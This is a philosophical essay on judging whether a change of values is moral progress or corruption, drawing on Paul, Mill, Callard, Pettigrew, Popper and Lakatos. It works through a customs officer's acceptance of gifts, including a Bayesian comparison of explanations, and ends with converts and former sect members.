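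Suppose a traveller is choosing between pineapple, which she likes, and durian, which she has never eaten, for breakfast. She can't put a value on the taste of durian, so she can't calculate which is the better choice. This hardly matters for breakfast, and she can toss a coin. Someone deciding whether to become a vampire also can't value the experience in advance, but that decision can't be reversed.

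Another problem would remain even if she could fill the gap. Imagine a woman who is happy without children and rates her present life at 7 out of 10 and life as a parent at 2. All the research indicates, and everyone she knows tells her, that if she had a child she would come to rate parenthood at 9. She should stay as she is according to her present values, but have the child according to the values she would acquire. Paul thinks that if the woman simply maximizes her utility, she has to replace her present self with one whose preferences she rejects.

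The friends' enthusiasm doesn't settle the matter either. Paul points out that they now have vampires' preferences instead of human ones, and in her précis she wonders whether the bite has twisted their desires.

### Choosing in order to find out

Paul suggests that people in this position should instead ask whether they want to discover who they would become. A woman might have a child because she wants to make that discovery, or decline because she doesn't. Either way she acts on a preference she already has, so her choice is rational and her own.

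Some critics reply that people can know more in advance than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Elizabeth Harman's suggestion that someone who has helped raise a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Amy Kind thinks a person with a good imagination can use the experience of babysitting to imagine parenthood. Paul answers Harman that anyone who learned that much from raising a sibling had already been transformed. The critics' case is weakest for people who gain or lose a sense, since nothing in their earlier lives resembles the change.

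Others say that people can know how good an experience is without knowing what it is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe what they saw. It seems rational to look. Paul replies that anyone who chooses this way relies on other people's ratings and leaves out what the experience would be like for themselves. *Arguing with the Vampire* (Bloom 2019) discusses the same disagreement about how far data on other people should guide such choices.

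Sarah Moss adds that people who have had an experience may differ in relevant ways from someone considering it. Suppose half of all women who give birth call it miraculous, but only a tenth of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who hasn't decided about the epidural can't conclude that she has a one-half chance of finding birth miraculous. Similarly, someone who hears vampires praise being a vampire needs to know which humans became vampires, and whether she is like them.

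The proposal itself also faces objections. Bykvist (2015), reviewing *Transformative Experience*, finds it surprising, because it seems that a person could rationally refuse to become a vampire without first asking how much she values discovery. Discovery also seems the wrong reason for having a child, who has interests too. And discovery gives no guidance to someone choosing between two transformative lives, because both would teach her something new about herself.

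The proposal therefore does little to help someone judge a change after it has happened, because a person who tries heroin to find out who she will become satisfies it as well as a person who takes up the cello for the same reason.

### What the gap in experience shows

A fact supports the claim that a change was progress only if we would expect to find it more often after progress than after corruption. The gap in experience fails this test because anyone who goes through a transformative experience can afterwards describe both lives, at least from memory, but could describe only one before. A heroin addict remembers sobriety, while someone who has never taken the drug doesn't know what it feels like. A man who has come to believe everything his sect's leader tells him remembers doubting, while his friends outside have never felt his certainty. The addict and the believer have the same advantage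 over their earlier selves as a new parent has, so the judge can't use it to decide which of them has improved.

Paul, in *The Paradox of Empathy* (2021), retells the story of Ulysses to make a related point. In Homer, the Sirens' song makes men destroy themselves, so Ulysses has himself tied to the mast. In Paul's version, people disagree about what the song does. Those who have heard it say it put them in touch with a deep truth, and those who haven't think the listeners' minds are damaged. Ulysses can't find out by imagining the song, because imagining it accurately would change him too. Paul concludes that what people say afterwards isn't independent of how they have changed. She applies this mainly to the standoff between religious believers and sceptics.

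If we left the matter there, no view that rests on a new experience could ever pass the test. But someone can explain a change without knowing what it is like, and the test requires an explanation. A doctor who has never taken heroin can explain why addicts crave it, praise it and stop caring about their jobs, often better than the addicts can. In Derek Parfit's story of the young Russian, a socialist nobleman expects to inherit a fortune and fears that wealth will make him lose his ideals. He asks his wife to regard him as no longer existing if that happens. He has never been a rich landowner who no longer believes in socialism, but he can already explain what would turn him into one.

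So the younger officer can explain the older man's change of mind without knowing what life at the port is like. The older man's experience counts in his favour only if it taught him something that this explanation leaves out. Suppose a woman gains her sight in a village where everyone else is blind. The villagers can't know what seeing is like, but she tells them that a cart is coming, and a minute later they hear it. They would have trouble explaining her success as a delusion. Galileo's successors embarrassed the older thinkers in a similar way. Vampires who claim to understand reality better than humans offer nothing comparable until they use their understanding to do something that humans can check.

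The older officer could try to do the same. If ten years have taught him to tell a friendly present from an attempted bribe, he should be able to say in advance which importers will later turn out to be smuggling, and his younger self could check the results. If he can only point to how natural the gifts now seem, he is in the vampires' position. Some moral gains don't require new experience. Pete, whose moral growth Taylor describes, only had to recognize an assumption he already held.

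### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill thought that the preferences of people who know both sides can settle which is better. In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism* (1861), he answered critics who called utilitarianism a doctrine fit for pigs because it makes pleasure the only good. He replied that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. As Gibbs (1986) explains in *Higher and Lower Pleasures*, Mill held that only the feelings and judgement of experienced people can measure this quality. If all or almost all of those who know two pleasures well decidedly prefer one, it is the better pleasure. If they disagree, Mill accepts the majority's view. He says that if a contented fool thinks his own life better than that of a dissatisfied Socrates, this is because the fool knows only his own side.

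The difficulty is that Socrates has never been a fool. He has eaten, drunk and slept, but always with philosophy on his mind, so he may not know how much a fool enjoys an idle afternoon.

Mill discusses a different problem, which is that many people who love everything noble when they are young become lazy and selfish as they get older. They have known both kinds of pleasure and seem to have chosen the lower. He admits that people often choose a nearer pleasure through weakness while knowing that it is worse, as when they ruin their health by overindulging. But such people haven't changed their values. He thinks those who give up the higher pleasures altogether have first lost the capacity to enjoy them. The capacity for nobler feelings is "a very tender plant, easily killed", and in most young people it soon dies if their work and company don't keep it alive.

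This is quite a good theory of error, because it names a cause and explains why the people concerned don't notice their loss. But Mill can use it to dismiss any witness he dislikes. If preferring the lower pleasure is enough to show that someone has lost the capacity for the higher, nobody's preference could count against Mill's view.

Mill's account offers a way to avoid this, because he says people lose the capacity for a higher pleasure before they come to prefer a lower one. Take a clerk who used to read poetry and now spends every evening playing cards. If Mill is right, poems began to bore him before he gave them up. But if he still enjoys a poem whenever a friend reads him one, and calmly goes back to his cards, he can compare the two, and his preference counts against Mill. The judge can check a change of values the same way, by asking whether someone lost the ability to appreciate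 the old view before he rejected it, or rejected it while he could still see its attraction.

The explanation also applies in the other direction. After years of training, a concert pianist may be unable to enjoy the songs she danced to at sixteen. If losing a capacity disqualifies the clerk as a judge, it disqualifies her too, though Mill would have counted her among his best witnesses. Mill wants to show that a human life is nobler than an animal's as well as more pleasant. In *No Philosophy for Swine*, Hauskeller raises the more basic objection that Mill can't do this without tacitly relying on values other than pleasure.

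The customs officer has both refused gifts and taken them, but that may not make him a competent judge. Mill's remark about work and company fits the port well, and the officer's younger self could quote it against him. Someone assessing him can test whether he still understands the strict view by asking about a case in which he has no stake, such as a magistrate who accepts wine from people whose lawsuits she will decide. If he sees at once why their opponents would object, he still understands it, and he needs to explain why gifts from importers are different. If he can't see the objection, we learn little from his preference.

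### Moving both ways between two lives

Mill's method looks most promising when people move in both directions, because the judge then has witnesses who began on each side. Two invented people can show how much such witnesses contribute. Ruth was born deaf, grew up signing, and at thirty received a cochlear implant, an electronic device that gives her a sense of hearing. Daniel grew up hearing, lost his hearing at thirty, and learned to sign. He now spends most of his time among Deaf people, who capitalize the word when they mean a community with its own language and customs.

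Ten years later, each prefers the life they moved to, and both say they hadn't understood how much they were missing. Ruth now thinks parents of a deaf baby should choose an implant, while Daniel thinks they should raise the child to sign. Real parents face this choice, usually before the child is three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Deaf and hearing communities each offer goods that the other can't.

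Ruth and Daniel have each experienced both lives, but they disagree about which is better. If such experience reliably showed which life was better, they should agree, so we can't conclude from Ruth's report alone that experience taught her this. Both may have adapted. People often come to value the life they have, which would lead Ruth and Daniel to say what they do whichever life was better. The majority rule doesn't help, since it would favour whichever life more people had moved into.

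With many such people, the judge could try to separate adaptation from everything else. Let *d* be the amount by which people who have known both lives would prefer hearing life if adaptation played no part, and let *a* be what adaptation adds to their rating of the life they now lead. People who have moved to hearing life, as Ruth did, will rate it above deaf life by *d* + *a*. People who have moved to deaf life, as Daniel did, will rate it above hearing life by *a* − *d*. If each group prefers its new life by 3 points, then *a* is 3 and *d* is 0, so adaptation explains both preferences. If the first group prefers its new life by 5 points and the second by only 1, then *a* is 3 and *d* is 2. The table gives other possible results.

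| People like Ruth prefer | People like Daniel prefer | What the reports suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing life | Deaf life | Adaptation, unless one preference is much stronger |
| Deaf life | Hearing life | Both miss what they lost |
| Hearing life | Hearing life | Some reason to think that those who know both would choose hearing |
| Deaf life | Deaf life | Some reason to think that those who know both would choose deafness |

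The arithmetic depends on three assumptions that may be false. The first is that adaptation is equally strong in both directions, although Ruth chose her implant and Daniel didn't choose to go deaf. The second is that a 5 from Ruth means the same as a 5 from Daniel. The third is that they moved between the same two lives, which is doubtful. Ruth grew up deaf among people who signed, and Daniel didn't. Her implant doesn't give her the hearing he had before he went deaf.

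Ruth and Daniel can still correct factual mistakes that people on the other side make. Ruth can tell hearing people who pity the deaf that her life before the operation was full of friends and conversation, and Daniel can tell people who have always been deaf what he misses. If the judge's statement of either view contains such mistakes, she should correct it.

Ruth and Daniel's testimony is much weaker evidence of what parents ought to do. Neither of them had an implant as a baby, and even a perfect measurement of what people prefer after living both lives wouldn't show what parents owe a child who hasn't lived either. To argue for their opinions, they would have to give reasons, such as how easily each child could talk to his own family, and people who have lived only one of the two lives can weigh those reasons too.

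### The learner who already knows she is missing something

Unlike the earlier selves discussed so far, many people who change their values already have some sense of what they will later learn. In *Aspiration* (2018), Agnes Callard discusses people who set out to acquire a value, such as a student who wants to learn to appreciate music for its own sake. The student can't yet give a music lover's reasons, because if she could, she would already have the appreciation she is after. But she isn't indifferent, since she takes the class and listens to pieces that still bore her.

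Callard says such people act on *proleptic* reasons, which are "acknowledged defective versions" of the reasons they expect to grasp later. The student's reason might be that serious people find something in late Beethoven and she would like to find it too. She knows this is a poor reason compared with the one she hopes to have. Thomason, reviewing *Aspiration*, reports Callard's view that people can act rationally while their idea of the good they seek is slightly inaccurate, provided they know it is. Callard also denies that becoming a parent is usually a single leap, because prospective parents often spend a long time learning and thinking about it beforehand.

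This gives the judge evidence from before the change, which the vampires didn't offer. The student's earlier self had already said that her view was incomplete and roughly how it needed correcting. When she later says that she used to hear only noise, she is confirming a judgement she made beforehand. Her earlier self wouldn't want to explain the change as a loss, because she was trying to bring it about. The young Russian did the opposite and condemned his later self in advance. The customs officer did neither. If at twenty-five he had thought himself too rigid and asked the senior men to teach him better judgement, his case would be somewhat stronger.

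It would be only somewhat stronger, because people can aspire to bad things. A boy who admires the local gangsters may be ashamed of his squeamishness and work hard to get rid of it. A new member of a sect may long to believe as firmly as the elders do. Each thinks his present grasp of a value is defective, but the squeamishness or doubt he wants to lose may be worth keeping. Callard's account is meant to explain how such a change can be rational and the person's own, not to show that every value people aspire to is worth having.

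The judge should also compare what the learner hoped for with what she got. Someone may take up wine to taste more and end up mainly enjoying that other people know less. The review essay *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* questions whether Callard describes learners correctly, objecting that the people in her examples have only an intellectual respect for their pursuits and no desire to engage in them. If ordinary learners already enjoy a little of what they are learning, the earlier self knows more than Callard allows and would be a better witness, since she could say what she liked in music before anyone trained her to like it.

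### Weighing the selves without judging them

Richard Pettigrew tries to avoid judging which values are better. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, he says he wrote his book on the subject after trying for a long time to decide whether to adopt a child. His values at the time might have favoured staying childless, while the values he would have as a parent might have favoured adopting. He argues that he should treat himself as a collective of many selves with different values, much like a society of people who disagree. According to the chapter summaries of *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a person should decide using the probabilities she accepts now and a weighted average of the values of her past, present and future selves.

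Take Ruth's decision at thirty, leaving out her past selves. Suppose she rates a deaf life at 7 and a hearing life at 4, and expects that after the operation she would rate a hearing life at 9. If she declines, her values stay the same and the score is 7. If she accepts, and gives weight *w* to her present self and 1 − *w* to her future self, the score is 4*w* + 9(1 − *w*), or 9 − 5*w*. The operation scores higher than declining if *w* is less than 0.4. With *w* at 0.25, it scores 7.75.

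She can't be sure she would adapt so well, but she can ask how others have fared. If a fifth of the people who have the operation later rate hearing life at only 3, her expected later rating drops to 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.8. With *w* still at 0.25, the operation now scores 6.85, so she should decline, and she has reached this answer without asking whether either self is mistaken.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections that Paul made in 2022. The first is that Pettigrew treats a person's future selves as though they were other people, when the person's difficulty is that she will become one of them. The second is that the average makes sense only if Ruth's 7 now and her 9 later are on the same scale. Research on how disabled people judge their own well-being suggests that such comparisons are hard to make. Pettigrew proposes a way to match the scales, but whether any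 such proposal succeeds is an open question.

Pettigrew's method has a more basic problem for someone judging a change of values. It is a way to choose when your values will change, whereas the asymmetry test is meant to determine whether a change was for the better, and the method can recommend a change for the worse. Suppose a man knows that if he starts taking a drug, he will come to value it above everything else. If he gives that later self enough weight, the weighted average of his selves' values will favor taking the drug. Most people would say that the addicted self should get little or no weight. But they would need a reason for giving it less weight than the self that Ruth would become, and any good reason would have to include what went wrong in how the addict came by his values.

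## Weighing one explanation against the other

How much weight the addict's values deserve depends on how he acquired them, and the customs officer's dispute with his younger self also depends on how he came to his view. The older man says he learned something at the port, while the younger man says gifts bought the older man's opinion. Both explanations fit the known events, so the judge has to work out how much that fit supports each one.

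### Explanations that fit every outcome

The philosopher Karl Popper (1962), in *Science*, recalls friends who admired the theories of Marx, Freud and the psychologist Alfred Adler because they seemed to explain practically everything in their fields. Studying one of these theories felt like a conversion. Afterwards his friends saw confirming cases everywhere and thought that anyone who disagreed was refusing to look.

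In 1919 Popper told Adler about a child whose case he thought didn't fit Adler's theory of inferiority feelings. Adler explained it easily, although he had never seen the child. Popper asked how he could be so sure, and Adler cited his "thousandfold experience".

Popper then decided that the new case showed only that someone could interpret it in the light of the theory. He imagines one man who pushes a child into the water to drown it, and another who gives his life trying to save it. A follower of Freud can say that the murderer suffers from repression and that the rescuer has achieved sublimation, turning the same impulses to a better use. A follower of Adler can say that both men felt inferior, and that the murderer had to prove he dared to commit a crime while the rescuer had to prove he dared to attempt a rescue.

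People explain changes of mind in this way too. Suppose a cynic at the port thinks every officer can be bribed. If an officer accepts a bottle, the cynic says the bribe was large enough, and if the officer refuses it, the cynic says he is holding out for more. The physician Samuel Cartwright could similarly attribute any slave's escape to a disease. Because the cynic counts himself right whatever the officer does, nothing the officer does is evidence for the cynic's opinion.

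However, evidence can support an explanation that doesn't rule anything out. Even if the gifts had won the older officer over, he might have kept his old opinion and felt ashamed, so no behaviour would strictly refute the younger man's account. But some behaviour is much more likely if that account is true than if it is false, and the judge has to estimate how much more likely.

### How one theory replaces another

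Popper's advice to scientists, in its simplest form, is to reject a theory when one of its predictions fails. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that good scientists often keep the theory, and are often right to. He explains why in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970).

To predict where a planet will be tonight, an astronomer needs Newton's laws and assumptions about the masses, positions and speeds of the bodies involved. If the planet turns up somewhere else, she knows at least one of the laws or assumptions is false, but she can't deduce which. She will usually keep Newton's laws and look for another body that might be pulling the planet off course. Lakatos calls the claims scientists refuse to give up the *hard core*, and the assumptions they adjust to save it the *protective belt*. A series of theories with the same hard core is a *research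 programme*.

Marxists and Freudians also protect a core, so doing so can't be what is wrong with their theories. Lakatos looks instead at what people gain from their adjustments. On his account, a new theory replaces an old one when it meets three conditions:

1. It has more content, which means that scientists can use it to predict facts that were improbable or impossible according to the old theory.
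2. It explains the old theory's success, by covering everything the old theory got right.
3. Some of its new content turns out to be true.

A research programme is *progressive* while its supporters' adjustments let them predict new facts and at least some of these predictions come true. It is *degenerating* when they only adjust it to fit what has already happened, or when their new predictions fail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) gives Lakatos's own examples of both. Edmond Halley watched part of a comet's path, calculated the rest with Newton's mechanics, and correctly predicted where and when it would return. Marxists predicted that the first socialist revolution would take place in the most industrialized society, but it took place in Russia. Lakatos complained that they thought up all their explanations for such failures after the event.

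The requirement to explain the old theory's success resembles the asymmetry test's requirement to explain why the earlier view seemed right, but is stricter. A belief that was wrong about everything may still have seemed right because it was comforting. Lakatos wants the new theory to keep whatever was correct in the old one, but scientists rarely manage this completely, as the case of phlogiston shows. The judge should therefore count such losses against the later view without rejecting it outright.

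Lakatos also had to revise his idea of a new fact. Astronomers had long known that Mercury's orbit shifts slightly in a way they couldn't explain with Newton's theory. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained the shift, but under Lakatos's original definition this didn't count as predicting a new fact, because the shift was already known. Lakatos accepted an amendment from his colleague Elie Zahar, under which a known fact can count as new for a research programme if rival programmes didn't predict it and nobody devised the programme's core to explain it. Mercury's shift met this definition because Newton's theory hadn't predicted it and Einstein had been working on other problems.

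The amendment matters for changes of values because the judge usually assesses them after they have happened. The facts she has are old, but they can still support an explanation that nobody made to fit them. If the younger officer had warned at twenty-five that gifts soften people who take them, the older man's change of mind would support the warning. It would support the same theory much less if the younger officer had thought of it only after hearing about the change.

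### What a moral view could predict

According to *A dialética das tradições de pesquisa de Alasdair MacIntyre* (Neto, 2020), MacIntyre's theory of moral traditions draws on both Kuhn and Lakatos and treats their views as complementary. In Neto's account, the contest between traditions depends partly on how well each side tells its own story and can represent its rivals, and partly on whether a rival fails by the rival's own criteria. It also depends on how fertile and adaptable each tradition is, and on how well its members solve the problems that arise. This list doesn't include predicting new facts, and it isn't clear what such a prediction would be in morals.

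We can predict who will believe that gifts are harmless from an explanation of why people come to believe it, but not from the claim alone. If officers learn from experience that gifts are harmless, the experienced officers should be the ones who believe it. If gifts change their opinions, it should be the officers who receive gifts. Most experienced officers at the port do receive them, so the judge has to look for experienced people who haven't received gifts, or inexperienced people who have.

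| Officers | What to expect if experience changes their opinions | What to expect if gifts change their opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Ten years at the port, and no gifts | Most think gifts are harmless | Most think gifts are wrong |
| New to the port, with gifts from the first month | Most think gifts are wrong | Most think gifts are harmless |

She would learn little from veterans who take gifts or newcomers who get none, because for each group both explanations lead her to expect the same opinions.

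The judge could also see whether someone's opinion changes once he no longer benefits from it. Suppose the service moves the older officer to an office where he never meets an importer. If he starts to think gifts are wrong again within a year, it becomes hard to believe that he had learned at the port that they were harmless. If he continues to think they are harmless, she learns less, because he still has years of gifts to excuse. The younger man had an interest too, because he wanted people to think he was honest, so she could ask whether he would have refused a bottle that nobody would ever know about.

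The same kind of prediction separates a useful adjustment from an excuse. Suppose the older officer turns down an expensive watch. This is awkward for the younger officer's theory, so he replies that the older man refused it to look honest. That reply alone only protects the theory. But if he adds that the older man will refuse expensive presents in front of others and accept them when alone, he has predicted something nobody had reason to expect, and the judge can investigate it. The older officer has an awkward fact of his own to explain if he calls the same bottle a courtesy at his desk and a bribe at someone else's. He might say that he knows his importers well enough to trust them, but then he should be willing to excuse any colleague who knows their own importers equally well.

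All these predictions are about how the older officer formed his view, so they help us judge how far to trust it but don't directly show whether gifts are wrong.

### The customs officer in numbers

Lakatos describes a new fact as one improbable given the old theory. The judge can use the same idea, with a little arithmetic, to compare two explanations of one man's change of mind. The numbers here are invented.

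Suppose she establishes three facts. The officer changed his mind only after he received the first gift. Colleagues in the export sheds, who get no gifts, still think it wrong to take them. He excuses taking gifts only at his own desk and calls it bribery when an officer elsewhere accepts the same things.

She considers two explanations for why he changed his mind. One is that he found out something true about gifts. The other is that he profited from the gifts, and would have changed his mind whatever the truth about gifts.

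For each fact, she asks how probable it would be if he had learned something, and how probable it would be if the gifts had corrupted him. If he was learning about the port, he could have changed his mind at any time, so she gives a change straight after the first gift a probability of 0.3. If the gifts corrupted him, she would expect the change at about that point, so she gives it 0.8. If there had been something to learn, some of his colleagues in the export sheds would probably have learned it too. And an officer who had discovered that gifts are harmless would normally excuse everyone's gifts.

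She starts by giving the older officer the benefit of the doubt. Before considering the facts, she thinks it ten times as likely that he learned something as that the gifts bought him. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, tells her how to revise this. In this case it says:

*new odds = old odds × (probability of the facts if he learned something ÷ probability of the facts if the gifts bought him)*

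She can apply the rule one fact at a time, as long as the facts are independent under each explanation.

| Fact | Probability if he learned something | Probability if the gifts bought him | Odds that he learned something | As a probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any facts | | | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| He changed his mind after the first gift | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.75 to 1 | 79% |
| Colleagues without gifts kept their view | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.94 to 1 | 48% |
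| He excuses only his own desk | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.13 to 1 | 12% |

Multiplying down the columns gives 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.006 if he learned something, and 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.448 if the gifts bought him. The second number is about 75 times the first, so odds of 10 to 1 that he learned something become odds of about 7.5 to 1 against it, a probability of about 12 per cent.

Suppose 11,000 officers have changed their minds, of whom 10,000 learned something and 1,000 sold their opinions. All three facts will be true of about 60 of the 10,000 and about 448 of the 1,000. So of the roughly 508 officers who fit all three facts, only about 60 learned something. The judge was right to think that most officers who change their minds are honest, but few of the honest ones fit all three facts, as this officer does.

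The arithmetic also shows what is wrong with the cynic's theory. If he would have been equally ready to explain the officer accepting the bottle or refusing it, he has no grounds for thinking either more likely. The officer's actual choice then supports his theory no more than a rival that also treated the two as equally likely, and less than any theory that gave good reason to expect that choice.

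### How far to trust the result

Lakatos would have disliked this calculation. He mocked philosophers who hoped a machine could "flash up instantly" how well the evidence confirms a theory. The judge can learn a lot from the calculation about what her verdict depends on, but she would be wrong to treat 12 per cent as a measurement.

Her starting odds matter less than one might expect. If she had begun thinking the two explanations equally likely, the probability that he learned something would be about 1 per cent. She would have to begin at about 75 to 1 in his favour to end up undecided, and if she began at 100 to 1, she would end at 57 per cent. The younger officer and the older one will choose very different starting odds, but if they accept the other probabilities, both should see that the facts count heavily against the older man.

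The older officer may object that he excuses only his own desk because it is the only one he knows about, and that a careful man who had learned something would do the same. If the judge is half persuaded, he might raise the probability that the officer would excuse only his own desk, given that he had learned something, from 0.1 to 0.5. The facts would then count against the officer by only about 15 to 1, and the probability that he learned something would rise to 40 per cent.

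She can look for evidence about such a disagreement. Other officers have presumably changed their minds about rules they had nothing to gain from, such as how to fill in a form. If only two of 20 such officers then insisted that everyone else should keep the old rule, she has some reason to stay near 0.1. If ten of the 20 did, 0.5 looks better. The numbers in the calculation represent claims about how people behave, and the two sides can investigate many of those claims together even if they disagree about gifts.

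Another weakness is that multiplying the probabilities treats the facts as independent. Suppose the officer moved from the export sheds to the import desks shortly before he changed his mind. The move would explain both why the first gift arrived when it did and why his old colleagues, who hadn't moved, kept their view. If officers can learn what importers are like only at the import desks, then an honest officer who changed his mind after the first gift would very probably have left unpersuaded colleagues in the sheds. The judge might therefore raise the probability that his colleagues kept their view, given that he learned something and changed his mind when he did, from 0.2 to 0.6. If she kept her other numbers, the probability that he learned something would be 29 per cent.

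If she makes both this change and the change from 0.1 to 0.5, it rises to 67 per cent. Neither change is unreasonable, and together they reverse the verdict. Much of the apparently decisive ratio of 75 to 1 came from counting nearly the same fact twice and from one disputed guess.

The calculation also leaves out other explanations. The officer may simply have picked up the opinions of the people he sat next to. That would be drift, since his colleagues' opinions could have been right or wrong. Suppose the judge thinks this four times as likely at the outset as that the gifts bought him. She gives the facts about the timing, the colleagues and the officer's own desk probabilities of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.2 on this explanation. Their product is 0.064. To compare all three explanations, she multiplies each product by its starting weight:

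| Explanation | Starting weight | Probability of the facts | Weight × probability | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He learned something | 10 | 0.006 | 0.060 | 8% |
| The gifts bought him | 1 | 0.448 | 0.448 | 59% |
| He copied his neighbours | 4 | 0.064 | 0.256 | 34% |

The probability that he learned something hardly changes, but the probability that the gifts corrupted him falls from 88 per cent to 59. The judge can be fairly confident that the older officer's opinion is poor evidence about gifts without being confident that he is corrupt. She also has to allow for mixed cases, because an officer may take bottles for the wrong reasons and still notice that they never change a decision.

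Finally, she can get almost any result by adding details. Suppose she says that the gifts bought him and that he is also the kind of man who changes his mind at once, works apart from his old colleagues and despises other desks. Each fact is then almost certain to follow, but she has described a much rarer kind of man and should lower the starting odds to match. If she doesn't, she is doing what Lakatos accused Marxists of doing, which was adding assumptions after the fact to protect a theory, even if she puts numbers on them.

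### When to give up on an explanation

Suppose the younger officer's predictions keep failing. The older man moves to an office without importers and still thinks gifts are harmless, and officers in the export sheds slowly come to agree with him. Each time, the younger man finds a new reason why his prediction failed. At some point he ought to stop explaining the failures away, but it is hard to say when.

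Paul Feyerabend, a philosopher of science and a friend of Lakatos, raised this difficulty against Lakatos in the volume that Lakatos and Musgrave edited. Lakatos had argued against rejecting a theory as soon as it fails, because a theory needs time to show its strengths. Feyerabend replied that Lakatos's standards have practical force only if they have a time limit, since what looks like degeneration may be the start of a long advance. But Lakatos's objection to immediate rejection also applies to any limit. If scientists may wait, "why not wait a little longer?" Feyerabend concluded that without a limit the standards were only a "verbal ornament".

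Lakatos had already conceded much of this. He says that no experiment decides between two programmes at the time, and that people call an experiment crucial only in hindsight. For example, Newton claimed Kepler's finding that planets move in ellipses as evidence for his own theory and against Descartes's. Lakatos reckons that it took about a hundred years for scientists generally to agree with Newton.

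A more embarrassing example came from Peter Urbach, who worked closely with Lakatos. In 1974 Urbach argued that the programme explaining differences between groups' IQ scores by their environments was degenerating. He thought the programme that attributed the differences to heredity was doing better. Thirteen years later, James Flynn published evidence that children and grandchildren had scored far higher than their parents and grandparents. Heredity couldn't explain these gains, because the groups were genetically the same. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Lakatos's theory allows for such reversals, but this one came uncomfortably soon.

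In a later essay, Lakatos replied that Feyerabend had confused assessing a programme with advising people whether to pursue it. Someone may rationally keep working on a degenerating programme even after a rival has overtaken it, as long as he doesn't deny its poor record. Taking a risk can be rational, and "what is irrational is to deceive oneself about the risk". Lakatos wanted the records of both sides to be public at all times. He added that journal editors should refuse papers from people who merely restate or patch a degenerating programme, and that foundations should refuse to fund them.

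That last remark weakens his reply, because an editor who rejects a paper does more than record how well a programme is doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem as a dilemma. If people act on Lakatos's verdicts, they may end a programme that would have recovered, but if they never act on them, it is hard to see what the verdicts are for. The entry leaves the question open.

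The judge can accept Lakatos's distinction without settling that question, because deciding what to do about the officer depends on both the probability that he learned something and the harm each mistake would do. Letting him keep taking gifts would harm importers if he has sold his opinion, while stopping the gifts would deprive him of some wine if he was right. Even a judge who thought there was a 67 per cent chance that he had learned something might stop the gifts, and she could do so without calling him corrupt.

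Stopping the gifts for a year would also give the judge new evidence. Before the year begins, she can ask both sides to write down what they expect the officer to think at the end of it. Each prediction will then have succeeded or failed by a set date, though neither side has to give up its moral view by then. If the officer still thinks gifts are harmless when the year is over, the younger man may say that a year was too short. Feyerabend is right that no rule settles how often the judge should accept that answer, so she should at least write down each time he gives it.

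## How a corrupt view can pass, and how a better one can fail

The younger officer had to think up his own account of why the older man changed, and the judge could note each time it failed. Members of some churches and political movements never have to think one up, because they learn why outsiders disagree while they are learning what to believe. They can soon explain why their old views were wrong and why those views had seemed right. If they have joined something corrupt, the asymmetry test may still count the change as progress, a false pass. A false failure happens when people come to better values before they can say what was wrong with the old ones.

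### Doctrines that explain their own doubters

A preacher may tell his congregation that sin blinds people who reject the gospel. Some psychoanalysts have treated a patient's disagreement as resistance, and some Marxists have attributed a contented worker's opinions to false consciousness. In each case the believer can explain why the doubter is wrong and why he doesn't see it. But the believer could give the same explanation for a doubter who had excellent reasons. Popper raised this objection to theories that explain everything.

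Believers can also use such a doctrine to dismiss the other side's explanation. Suppose a young woman joins a sect, and her brother says she joined because she was lonely and the members were kind to her. His explanation is decent, but she has learned to hear such remarks as envy, or as the devil speaking through people she loves. If she judges her own change, she will conclude that she can explain her brother's view but he can't explain hers. An outside judge would count his explanation and find that each side can explain the other.

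It would be a mistake to reject every explanation of this sort, because people can be misled about their own situation. The phrase "false consciousness" comes from Friedrich Engels, who wrote in 1893 that an ideological thinker doesn't know the "real motive forces" behind his thinking. *Prospects for pure procedural moral progress* (2023), a paper on the philosopher Philip Kitcher's theory of moral progress, discusses his narrower use of the phrase. Kitcher applies it to communities where some people accept that certain ways of life are not for them, although they could have lived them successfully. His main example is women who don't protest the roles a patriarchal society allows them.

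The paper lists mistaken beliefs that could keep people in this condition. People may think that an institution is natural or inevitable, or that what serves one class serves everybody. They may also fail to notice that a belief confirms itself. As Buchanan and Powell describe, if a society bars women or people of colour from all but the most basic schooling, they have little chance to show what they can do, and everyday experience then seems to prove that they are less able.

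People can check a claim like this by looking at how women do once universities admit them. They can't check the preacher's claim about sin unless he can name something the blinded person gets wrong that both sides can look up. The judge can also ask believers to describe a doubter who has good reasons. If they can't imagine one, she learns nothing about any particular doubter from their explanation.

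### People who join and people who leave

Sociologists who studied new religious groups in the 1970s and 1980s often met converts and former members who explained away each other's beliefs. David Snow and Richard Machalek, drawing partly on Snow's fieldwork in an American Buddhist movement, described how converts rebuild their life stories. Events that once seemed unimportant now seem significant, and the convert starts to attribute nearly everything, including old troubles at work or at home, to one kind of cause. James Beckford, who interviewed Jehovah's Witnesses in Britain, found that their accounts of conversion followed the movement's teaching about how people reach the truth. The Witnesses described patient study and gradual understanding, and said little about sudden revelation.

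People who leave a group may rebuild their stories in the same way and say that it brainwashed them. In 1979 David Bromley, Anson Shupe and Joseph Ventimiglia wrote about "atrocity tales" told against the Unification Church. These stories presented an event as a flagrant violation of a basic value, and they argued that opponents used them to justify controlling the group. Bryan Wilson later argued that neither researchers nor courts should readily trust a former member's testimony, because former members have to justify both joining and leaving, and can do so by blaming their old companions.

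Some evidence supports this suspicion. In the 1980s James Lewis surveyed more than 150 former members of such groups. Some had gone through deprogramming, in which relatives hired someone to talk a member out of his beliefs, sometimes after abducting him. Those who had been deprogrammed were much more likely than those who had left unaided to say they had been brainwashed. Stuart Wright interviewed 45 people who had left three controversial groups of their own accord. About two thirds said they felt wiser for the experience, and fewer than one in ten said the group had duped or brainwashed them.

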